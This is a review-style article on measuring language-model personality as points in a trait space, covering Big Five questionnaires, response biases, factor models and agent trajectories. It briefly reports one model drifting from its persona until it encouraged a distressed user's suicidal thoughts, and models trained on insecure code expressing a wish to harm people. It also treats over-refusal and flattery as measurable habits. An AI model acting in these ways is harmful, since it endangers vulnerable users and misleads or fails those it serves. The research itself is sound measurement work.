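# Measuring language model personality as a position in a space of behavioural traits

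## Traits, scores and positions in a space

Large language models differ in how they behave. Some hedge more than others, for example, and only some ask before deleting a file. Researchers call the recurring part of these differences a model's personality, and some of them try to measure it with tools from the study of human personality. They score each model on a set of traits, such as caution and talkativeness, and treat the scores as coordinates, so that each trait is an axis and each model is a point. *Persona Cartography* (2026) treats the characters a model can play as "positions in a space of behavioural traits".

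Describing a language model's personality as a point in a space assumes more than describing it with a list of adjectives. It assumes that repeated measurements give similar scores, that a few scores can summarise many behaviours, and that distances and directions in the space are meaningful. Any of these assumptions could turn out to be false for language models.

### One model, many personas

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed a language model an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and web conversations, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) until it is good at guessing what text comes next. Much of that text is by or about people, so good guesses depend on some model of how people act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her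 for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model fresh from pre-training helped to write the story, which ends with David giving her a lukewarm reference. That ending only makes sense if something in the network keeps track of what Linda and David each want.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust its weights to make helpful, accurate and harmless lines more likely. The trained model still predicts text, but mostly this character's lines.

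A persona is the character a model is acting as at a given time, and the default Assistant is one persona among many. An instruction at the start of a conversation can make the model act as a tutor or a pirate. The persona can also change during a conversation without anyone asking for it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved further from its default persona as the conversation went on, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

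Marks and colleagues think that much of an assistant's behaviour follows from the traits of the Assistant character, but they are unsure how complete that account is. In particular, they leave open whether the network has some agency of its own behind the character. Researchers can measure personality without settling this question, as long as they treat each score as describing a model acting as a particular persona under particular instructions.

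### Traits as patterns of behaviour

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across situations and differs between models or personas. A single polite reply is not enough to show that a model is polite, and a habit that every model shares to the same degree, such as writing grammatical English, cannot distinguish them on an axis. Psychologists similarly distinguish traits from passing states. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008), a history of the field, reports that people think of states as brief and externally caused, and want to see a behaviour more often and in more situations before they call it a trait. If a model rages because its instructions tell it to, its rage is closer to a state.

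*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this behaviourist view for language models, without reference to feelings or experience. Its method is to draw a set of inputs, collect the model's responses, and apply a function that turns the whole record of input–response pairs into a score. For truthfulness, the score can be the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. The paper calls a list of such scores, one for each measure, a character. This list has the form of a position in a space, with each score as a coordinate.

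Ward and colleagues add a condition about consistency. A program that answered at random might look truthful on one small sample by luck, so they sample repeatedly and measure how far the scores stray from a given value by averaging the squared differences. In one experiment they put yes-or-no questions about LGBTQ people to several models, scored each model by the percentage of hostile answers to 100 questions, and repeated the draw 100 times. GPT-4 had the lowest scores and the narrowest spread, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 scored higher and varied more. Those models are long out of date, but it is still important to report the spread along with the score.

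The same experiments showed that a model can stay stable on one trait while changing on another. Ward and colleagues inserted answers into the earlier part of a conversation and measured the model's later answers. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers stayed roughly the same whatever they had inserted, but its truthfulness came to match that of the inserted answers once enough of them were false. They call a trait stationary if it stays the same and reflective if it follows the earlier answers.

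Later work has often also avoided claims about inner life. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), despite its title, uses "personality" only for patterns of answers to questionnaires and makes no claim that models have traits in the human sense. But this restraint limits what trait words can explain. If "caution" only means how often a model asks permission, then saying that it asked permission because it is cautious explains nothing. The word is useful only when the score also helps predict some other behaviour.

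### The Big Five

Many studies of language models take their axes ready-made from human psychology, and the usual choice is the Big Five, also called OCEAN after the initials:

- openness: intellectual, imaginative, independent-minded
- conscientiousness: orderly, responsible, dependable
- extraversion: talkative, assertive, energetic
- agreeableness: good-natured, cooperative, trustful
- neuroticism: easily upset, the opposite of calm

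Psychologists found these five traits by starting with the words in a dictionary. The lexical hypothesis holds that the differences between people that matter most in social life end up as words, so a language's vocabulary contains a long but finite list of the traits its speakers have found worth naming. John and colleagues describe how researchers shortened this list. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found almost 18,000 terms in an unabridged English dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell began with the 4,500 that named traits, rather than moods, evaluations or physical features, and cut them to 35. He cut so many largely because factor analysis was impractical to run on a long list in the 1940s. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved dimensions behind the way many ratings vary together.

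Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal then reanalysed ratings from eight samples of people and found the same five factors recurring. Since Cattell's cuts to the list of traits might have shaped that result, Lewis Goldberg started from a list of 1,710 adjectives, and found the five factors again. He also found them with 475 common adjectives, where people's ratings of themselves gave nearly the same structure as their peers' ratings of them. That agreement is a large part of why psychologists trust the scheme.

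Each of the Big Five traits is very broad, which is why Goldberg chose the word "big". Two people with equal extraversion scores can differ in many narrower ways. The scheme also generalises less well than its fame suggests. *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* (Saucier, 2022) notes that it originated in Western samples and Germanic languages, and that its dimensions often replicate only weakly or in part.

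There is some evidence that traits derived from words suit systems that learn from words. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It derived the model's internal representation of each trait separately, from examples of contrasting behaviour, and found that the relations between traits matched a structure derived from millions of human ratings. So the model has learned from text how traits are related in people. However, this finding concerns how the model represents people, and its own behaviour could still vary along quite different dimensions.

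### Self-report, observers and recorded behaviour

Psychologists sort evidence about personality by where it comes from, and Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, apply their scheme to AI. Self-report is what a model says about itself, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Observer ratings are what others say about it; here the observer is often an LLM judge, meaning a second language model that rates the first one's outputs against a written description. Recorded behaviour is what the model actually did. (For people the scheme also includes life outcomes, the records someone accumulates in the world.)

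Self-report is easy to collect from any model that can answer questions, but the answers can follow a regular pattern for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they contain, as the standard example. A model with that habit will look neurotic on a questionnaire that lists worries and serene on one that lists calm habits. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between models' self-reported extraversion and how energetically they wrote while working, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

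*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* explains that an observer's rating mixes the target's traits with the observer's own stereotypes and biases, and that using several raters helps to separate them. Agreement between judges is necessary for accuracy, because if two judges disagree about a trait, at least one is wrong. It is not sufficient, because judges can share a prejudice, and LLM judges that learned from much the same text may well do so.

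Recorded behaviour is scarce for people, because they are expensive to follow around and act differently when they know someone is watching. It is plentiful for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and observations. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories that others had published, and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They measured, for example, how often an agent plans and what share of its words express certainty. This still involves some judgement, because a language model (GPT-OSS-120B) was used to label which steps counted as planning. But it labelled one small act at a time and the labels were then counted, whereas an observer's rating reflects an overall impression of the agent's character.

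### The coordinate model

A trait space is a space whose axes are traits and in which a model or persona is a point. Its position is the list of its scores on all the axes. The link between a position and actual behaviour is an equation:

y(m, j) = Σₖ loading(j, k) × score(m, k) + error(m, j)

The symbols mean the following.

- m is a model or persona.
- j is one measured behaviour, such as the share of steps in which an agent states a plan.
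- k is a trait. The sign Σₖ means "add up over all the traits", from the first to the last.
- y(m, j) is how much of behaviour j model m showed, relative to the average of the models under comparison.
- score(m, k) is the coordinate of model m on trait k.
- loading(j, k) is the weight that connects trait k to behaviour j. A large loading means that the behaviour depends heavily on the trait, and a negative one means that more of the trait brings less of the behaviour.
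- error(m, j) is whatever remains: chance, effects of the particular task, and anything peculiar to that behaviour in that model.

Suppose there are two traits, planfulness and talkativeness, and a model scores +1.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second. Stating a plan has a loading of 0.8 on planfulness and 0.1 on talkativeness, so the equation gives an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.15. If the measured value is 1.30, the error is 0.15. The same two scores, which are the model's position, give an expected value for every other behaviour on the list. For example, returning to the plan after a failed command has a loading of 0.7 on planfulness and 0 on talkativeness, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

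The equation also restricts how behaviours can vary together. Suppose that the behaviours and the scores are in standard units, that the two traits are uncorrelated across models, and that the errors are unrelated to the traits and to one another. Then the correlation between the two behaviours must equal the sum of the products of their loadings, here 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.56. Dozens of behaviours have hundreds of such correlations, and a handful of traits must account for all of them. Zhao and colleagues fit a model of this form to their trajectories, estimating the loadings from the correlations.

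The loadings do not depend on the model m, so a given level of planfulness must affect the same behaviours by the same amount in every model. If one model writes its plans out and another plans just as much but leaves no trace of it in the text, the second will be scored as unplanful. The effect of a trait also cannot vary with the situation, so a model that is careful with code and reckless in conversation gets a middling score for caution, which is accurate in neither setting.

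### What a point can stand for

In the work of Zhao and colleagues, each point represents a whole model, which helps someone choose a model or compare versions. An agent scores high on one of their factors, "energetic", when it narrates its own checking in the first person with cheerful interjections. The Claude 4.0 to 4.5 models are among the highest on this factor, and Claude Opus 4.8 is among the lowest. A benchmark success rate would not show this difference, which matters to users who read an agent's running commentary all day.

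A point can also represent one persona within a single model. Lu and colleagues had each of three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the network's internal activity for each one. The default Assistant lay close to one end of the main axis of variation. Such a map is interesting mainly for showing movement during use, as in the conversation with the distressed user. A developer could watch for this movement while a conversation is under way.

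The points can also be copies of one model that differ in some later training. *Persona Cartography* makes such copies deliberately, using small trained changes to the weights called adapters. Training can also change traits unintentionally. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that further training a model on third-person stories about human characters can pass those characters' traits on to the Assistant, although the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss a more alarming case, in which training on insecure computer code led models to express a wish to harm people. Tests of coding alone would have missed this change. A developer can measure a model's position before and after training to check for movement on axes that the training was not meant to change.

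The same axes may not serve all these purposes. The main axis that Lu and colleagues found runs from Assistant-like characters to fantastical ones. It separates a consultant from a ghost very well, but commercial assistants in their default state could all sit near the same end of such an axis, which would then hardly distinguish them.

### Where zero is

Scores need an origin and a unit, and for traits neither comes from nature. The usual solution is to take both from a comparison group. One subtracts the group's mean from the raw score and divides by the group's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely its members spread around the mean:

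standard score = (raw score − group mean) ÷ group SD

A model's standard score depends on the group it is compared with, even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model gets a raw score of 70 for caution. In a group with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (SD) of 5, its standard score is (70 − 60) ÷ 5 = +2, which makes it exceptionally cautious for that group. In a group with a mean of 68 and an SD of 10, its standard score is (70 − 68) ÷ 10 = +0.2, which is ordinary.

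Zhao and colleagues standardise their factor scores in this way, so each score gives a model's standing relative to the other models in their sample, and a model's coordinates can change when someone adds new models. If most developers make their models more cautious next year, an unchanged model's score will move towards the reckless end. Comparisons over time therefore need either a fixed reference group or the raw scores.

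A fixed rating scale avoids this problem, but its zero is also arbitrary. The LLM judge in *Persona Cartography* rates each trait from −4 to +4, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores about 2 on openness. Zero is only the middle of the scale, so this score doesn't show that the model is open-minded in any absolute sense. The score also leaves room for an increase of only about 2 points, compared with a decrease of about 6. For modified copies of one model, the natural origin is the unmodified original, and the useful figure is the change from it.

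### Four commitments

Anyone who treats trait scores as coordinates takes on four claims, and experiments can test each of them.

1. Scores repeat. The same model, measured again with other questions, other wording or another task, should land near the same place. The general name for this is reliability: how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Repeating an identical questionnaire is a weak test, since a habit of agreeing with everything repeats too. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* accordingly ties a trait-driven profile to its reappearance across items, framings and tasks.

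2. Few axes summarise many behaviours. If every behaviour varied independently, the space would need as many axes as there are behaviours, and would be the original table of measurements under another name. Zhao and colleagues get from 79 behaviours to six factors. Those 79 are the survivors of 318 candidates, however; the rest did not repeat well enough, did not carry over between tasks or did not tell models apart. The six factors summarise the part of behaviour that was trait-like to begin with.

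3. Positions predict behaviour that nobody used to compute them. This is the main test of validity, or how far a measurement captures what its name says. A planfulness score that comes from counting plans will of course agree with the number of plans. It would be more impressive if it told us how the same model handles a task of a sort that never entered the calculation.

4. Shifts along the axes add up. In the equation, one more unit of a trait changes a behaviour by the size of the loading, whatever the other scores happen to be. So a change to a model that raises agreeableness and another that raises conscientiousness should, together, produce the sum of their separate effects. *Persona Cartography* finds this to be approximately true of its adapters, with some side effects on other traits.

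Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A model might get the same questionnaire profile on repeated tests, yet the profile might predict nothing about its behaviour. Another set of scores might be repeatable and both summarise and predict behaviour well, even though shifting a model along one axis also affects its position on others. Those scores would still be a good guide for choosing between models, but a developer could not use the axes to adjust one trait without changing others.

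## Choosing which traits to measure

Researchers must choose a list of traits before they can place a model in a trait space. They can take the traits from human psychology, usually the Big Five. They can start with a long list of trait words and see whether a few broad axes emerge. Or they can choose habits peculiar to AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), adding unrequested disclaimers, and flattering the user.

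The choice of traits limits which differences between models the space can show. Big Five questionnaires have no items on over-refusal, so two assistants can get identical scores even if one refuses far more harmless requests than the other.

### What speaks for a human scheme

The Big Five gives researchers a common vocabulary. Most readers have some idea of what "agreeable" and "conscientious" mean, and two laboratories that both measure agreeableness can compare their results. The tests already exist, and very many people have taken them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compared 56 models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 questions. The human mean and SD can also serve as the origin and unit for each trait.

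*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) describes the Big Five as robust predictors of people's behaviour and life outcomes. If the same were true of models, a short questionnaire would predict much of their behaviour. But the evidence comes from people, so researchers would have to establish each link again for models.

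Models do give orderly answers to human tests. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptom-related scales, though it left checks against behaviour out of its scope. However, a stable profile can be nearly the same profile for every model. *AI Psychometrics* describes the Big Five profiles of six English language models as "surprisingly homogeneous". *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave a Big Five questionnaire to three OpenAI models 20 times each, with these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

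| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

The three models are within 0.03 points of one another on agreeableness, where the human SD is 0.72. They are further apart on conscientiousness and extraversion, so the questionnaire detects some differences. But on four of the five traits, all three models are on the flattering side of the human mean.

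### Trait words and what models learn from them

Starting from a long list of words avoids deciding in advance how many traits there are or what they are. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five this way, so an obvious experiment is to repeat their procedure with a language model providing the descriptions.

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) used 100 trait adjectives in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. They showed models a personal story, asked for one adjective describing its author, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the 100. This produced a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table. Five components explained 74.3% of the variance, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five. However, the five dimensions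 were already in the stories, because GPT-4 had written them under instructions to write as someone with particular Big Five traits. The result is therefore less of a rediscovery than the title suggests, but it does show that models can pick up the dimensions from prose.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* used a much longer list of traits and a human standard that did not assume the Big Five. The human data came from a website where 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales between opposite traits, such as cowardly–brave. After filtering, the researchers had average ratings of 2,000 characters. The correlations between pairs of scales give a map of how people think traits go together. Two scales are close on this map if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

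For the model side, the researchers worked with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct in these steps:

1. For each scale, a second language model wrote ten situations in which people at the two ends would act differently.
2. Qwen responded to each situation while playing a character from one end, for instance Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". There were five characters for each end and three responses per character and situation.
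3. An LLM judge discarded responses that did not clearly express the intended end.
4. The researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the remaining responses at each end, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a list of 3,584 numbers, which they treat as the model's representation of that trait.
5. They correlated these lists for every pair of scales, which gave a second map to set beside the human one.

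The two maps covered 385 scales, which form 73,920 pairs. The correlation between the maps was 0.77, and it was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms.

Some of this agreement may come from the choice of characters. For each end of a scale, the researchers picked the five characters that people had rated most extreme, using the same human ratings that they later used as the standard. Only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places (385 scales × 2 ends × 5 characters), so many scales shared characters, and scales that people rate alike would have shared the most. This could make those scales' representations similar whatever the model had learned about the traits. In a check on 220 scales, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of the agreement did not depend on them.

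Two components accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's trait representations. One ran from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the other from cold to warm. In 1968, psychologists had found much the same two axes in people's judgements about which trait words are similar. The number of axes depends on what goes into the table and how much detail the researcher wants to keep, so a list of trait words need not produce five.

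### Describing people and differing from other models

An analysis of this kind finds the dimensions along which the rows of its table differ. For Suh and colleagues, the rows were story writers. In the other study, the rows were fictional characters in the human half and parts played by a single model in the model half. No row in either study was a language model in its default state, so neither analysis could show how models differ from one another, or establish that the Big Five, or warmth and competence, are the right axes for them. Finding axes for assistants requires a table in which each row is a different model.

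### The Big Five across 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, built such a table. They compared how well five Big Five questionnaires suit language models, then gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families.

Differences between the 244 models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores on a Big Five questionnaire, so the questionnaire is a poor instrument for telling them apart. The models may still differ in behaviour that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

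The five traits also overlapped heavily. Four of the scales correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so a model's score on one of them almost determined its scores on the other three.

Such a collapse distorts distances as well as wasting axes. Suppose two models differ by one unit on whatever the four scales share, and so by one unit on each of the four. The distance between them is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, while two models that differ by one unit on the remaining trait are only 1 apart. The shared quality would count twice as much as the other trait simply because four scales measure it.

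### How flattering answers can merge the scales

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, note that on the Big Five scales, high scores are generally desirable for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low scores for neuroticism. If some respondents favour the flattering answer more than others do, they will score closer to the desirable end of all five scales.

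A small model of the scores shows how strong this effect would have to be. Turn neuroticism round, so that up is desirable on every scale, and write

score(m, t) = own(m, t) + lean(m)

where own(m, t) is whatever is specific to trait t in model m, and lean(m) is how strongly model m favours the desirable answer. Suppose that the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the lean, that each has variance V across models, and that the lean has variance D. Any two scales then have D in common, and each has a total variance of D + V, so

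correlation = D ÷ (D + V)

For a correlation of 0.92, D must be 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5 times V, so the lean would have to vary between models far more than anything specific to one trait.

If every model leaned equally towards the desirable answers, all the averages would rise but the correlations would stay the same. For scales to merge, models have to differ in how much they lean, and training is a likely reason why they do. Zierahn and colleagues compared models that had only been pre-trained with versions trained to follow instructions, and the trained versions scored closer to the desirable ends. A sample that mixes models with more and less of this training would contain the kind of variation that merges scales.

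Experiments with people support the mechanism. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) compared ordinary Big Five items with versions reworded so that neither answer looks better. For example, "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". Among the ordinary items, more desirable items were more strongly related to a general tendency to rate oneself well, with a correlation of 0.72 across items. Among the reworded items, the correlation was only 0.09. With neutral wording, they also found little support for broader factors spanning several of the five traits.

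Language models lean towards desirable answers when a conversation looks like a personality test. Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 100 questions one at a time and in batches of 20, changing only the number of questions per prompt. Batching moved its scores towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

Agreeing with everything could also merge scales if most of their items point the same way. Test designers guard against this by mixing items such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool", so that blanket agreement cancels out. Mixing items does not correct for a tendency to give desirable answers, because a respondent who wants to look calm will reject the first statement and accept the second. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* makes the same point,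 noting that desirability would show up as a trait in its analysis.

The shared dimension may partly reflect a real difference between models. It does if the models with the most flattering answers also behave more calmly and considerately. Even then, it should be a single axis with a name that describes it accurately.

### Human factors that fail to reappear

Earlier studies had found that models' answers do not group the way people's do, but they obtained their variation differently, which affects how strong their evidence is.

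In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. In human answers to this test, the items for each trait load mainly on one component, and oppositely worded items load with opposite signs. None of the three language models produced this pattern. The researchers also measured how well a five-factor model fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 counts as acceptable. The language models scored between 0.24 and 0.58. People scored 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so the five-factor model does not fit their answers well either.

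Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, would not have revealed the problem. It measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together, and values above 0.7 normally count as good. Llama 2 reached 0.94 when it could see its previous answers, although its answers did not fit the five factors at all. A high alpha shows that the items share some influence, which need not be the trait the scale is named after.

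The personas are a weakness of this experiment. One was a vegan who works in marketing, practises yoga and meditates. This gives little information about how anxious or orderly someone is, so the model had little basis for varying its answers along the Big Five. With richer descriptions, the answers might have reproduced more of the human pattern.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave 365 people and three GPT models two tests. One had 60 items and measured six traits, five close to the Big Five, plus honesty-humility. The other measured dark traits such as psychopathy. Each model answered about 400 times, without personas, at different settings of the randomness in its output. People's answers to the six-trait test largely grouped as the theory predicts. For the two models with enough variation to analyse, the first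 factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. Those items covered different traits, which suggests that the direction of the wording was the common influence.

GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty, but there is no good reason to interpret that score as we would a person's, because the scales relate to each other differently in the model. Its psychopathy scores correlated positively with its honesty-humility scores (0.41), whereas the correlation in people is negative (−0.57). A safety team that saw only the averages might have taken the cruelty score as a warning.

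However, repeated answers from one model are a strange substitute for a population. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 400 times, the small variations between attempts would probably not reproduce the Big Five either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population. Their results are good evidence against reading human meanings into a model's questionnaire scores, but weaker evidence about the axes along which models differ. The comparison of 244 models gives more direct evidence about those axes, and it also counts against the Big Five.

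### Rewriting the questions

One reply is that the questions were unsuitable for language models. "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, so a model's disagreement may reflect low sociability or only the fact that it does not go to parties.

Zierahn and colleagues found some support for this reply. They assessed content validity, which is how well a set of questions represents what it is supposed to measure. The original items, written for humans, fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level. So questions about extraversion can be written in a way that makes sense for a model.

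This makes the questions meaningful, but it cannot create differences between models that differ little, and it does not stop a model from choosing the flattering answer. Zierahn and colleagues also chose their questionnaire for its content validity before giving it to the 244 models, so they found the 3% and the collapse of the four scales even with the most suitable questions available.

Other changes address the flattery directly. Neutral wording reduces it in people. Okada and colleagues instead paired statements that were about different traits but almost equally desirable, and asked models which was more accurate. Across nine models, this substantially reduced the shift in scores that appears when a model is told to make a good impression, and the scores still largely matched the personas the models were playing. But those personas had deliberately varied Big Five profiles. The method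 can recover differences that exist, but default assistants may not differ much on these five traits.

### Habits peculiar to assistants

If models differ little on human traits, researchers can start from behaviours on which models are known to differ. Over-refusal, unrequested disclaimers and flattery all vary with post-training, and users notice them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about such habits, and the answers formed five factors distinct from the Big Five.

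Traits chosen specifically for language models, such as flattery and needless refusal, have no human norms and no decades of research on what their scores predict. The list also reflects what worried researchers when they wrote it, so it omits habits that nobody had noticed yet. Because flattery and needless refusal are plainly faults, a questionnaire about them still encourages a model to deny them. These traits are easier to observe directly than human personality traits, since a researcher can count refusals and disclaimers in a model's output.

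### Matching the axes to the purpose

The best list depends on what the points stand for and what someone wants to do with the map.

- For choosing between assistants, or comparing versions of one, start from assistant habits. Big Five scores would mostly show that the candidates resemble one another.
- For mapping the characters that a single model can play, human trait words are a good choice. Characters differ widely on them, and at least one model organises them much as people do. The Big Five will do for an overview, and a longer list is better for separating similar characters.
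- For checking whether further training has changed a model by accident, use a long and mixed list that includes unpleasant traits such as hostility. Nobody knows beforehand which axis will move.
- For using models as substitutes for human survey participants, a human scheme is unavoidable, because the comparison is with people. The human factor structure should reappear in the models' answers before anyone interprets the scores.

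A pilot study can catch the two failures that Zierahn and colleagues found in any list of traits. Researchers can measure a varied sample of the models or personas in question, drop the traits on which they hardly differ, and merge those that correlate at around 0.9. Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter screen of this kind to recorded behaviour and removed three quarters of their candidates.

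## Eliciting behaviour and turning it into scores

To score a model on a set of traits, researchers can ask it to rate statements about itself, choose an answer to an everyday dilemma, or act out one of two traits. They can also let it write freely and have an LLM judge rate the result. The procedures later in this list are closer to ordinary use, but their scores depend more on how a judge interprets what the model wrote.

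### Rating-scale questionnaires

On a questionnaire, the model rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A statement is reverse-keyed if agreeing with it indicates less of the trait, as with "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. The scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the answers for the trait.

The model can write its answer, or researchers can take the number from "1" to "5" that the model gives the highest probability. The second method always produces an answer, but it needs access to the model's probabilities. Either method takes little compute, since even a long questionnaire has only about 300 items.

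Written answers vary from run to run, so researchers repeat the test. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the averages and standard deviations of scores over 20 runs. On extraversion, the averages for GPT-4o and GPT-5 were 0.05 points apart, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.37. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance error, is √(0.28² + 0.37²) ÷ √20 = 0.10, so this gap could easily be chance. On conscientiousness, the gap was 0.57, about seven times its standard error. Repeating the test reduces chance error in the averages, but not bias from habits such as agreeing with everything.

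### Agreement bias and the order of the options

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* separates the trait from a habit of preferring one end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, its model of the answers is

mean answer to forward items = trait + bias

mean answer to reverse-keyed items = (6 − trait) + bias

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

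trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − 3

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward items for neuroticism and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The forward items alone would have given it a score of 4.2, which looks anxious, and the reverse-keyed items alone would have given it 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, which looks fairly calm.

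People who agree more with the forward items for neuroticism tend to agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Across the 56 language models in the study, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed that they worry also tended to agree that they keep their cool. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Over all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

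This tendency is broader than acquiescence (agreement bias), because some of the models more often chose the low end of the scale. Training models to please users might explain why some agree too much, but not why others disagree too much.

The bias can also make a poor test look reliable. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The same happened with tasks in which a model chooses between a safe and a risky gamble, if the risky one always has the same label, because a model that prefers "B" then looks consistently bold or timid.

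Most of the 56 models were small open ones. The ten proprietary models averaged about half as much bias as the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09). So the percentages probably overstate the problem for leading assistants. A balanced questionnaire removes this bias from the trait score, but not the effect of socially desirable answering.

The order of the options affects the answers too. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave questionnaires to eight models, then reversed the scale so that it began with disagreement. On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, this changed 62% of the answers on average, compared with 23% when they reworded the questions. The models also declined to answer 54% of the questions when they could reply freely. These were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may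 do better. Still, any study can present both orders and report how often the answers change.

### Eighteen models and 1,250 prompts

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case for questionnaires. It tests 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, giving each a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, along with 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

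Each prompt contained one item, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. It also contained a short biography for the model to adopt, such as that of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale gave 1,250 versions of every test. The tests had 419 items in all, so each model gave 523,750 answers.

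They then checked whether the two Big Five questionnaires agreed. A model's extraversion score on one, for example, should correlate strongly with its extraversion score on the other, and much less with its scores on the other four traits. They required the first kind of correlation to exceed the second by at least 0.40 on average. The right-hand column below is calculated from their figures by subtraction.

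| Model | Same trait on both questionnaires | Difference | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (pre-training only) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

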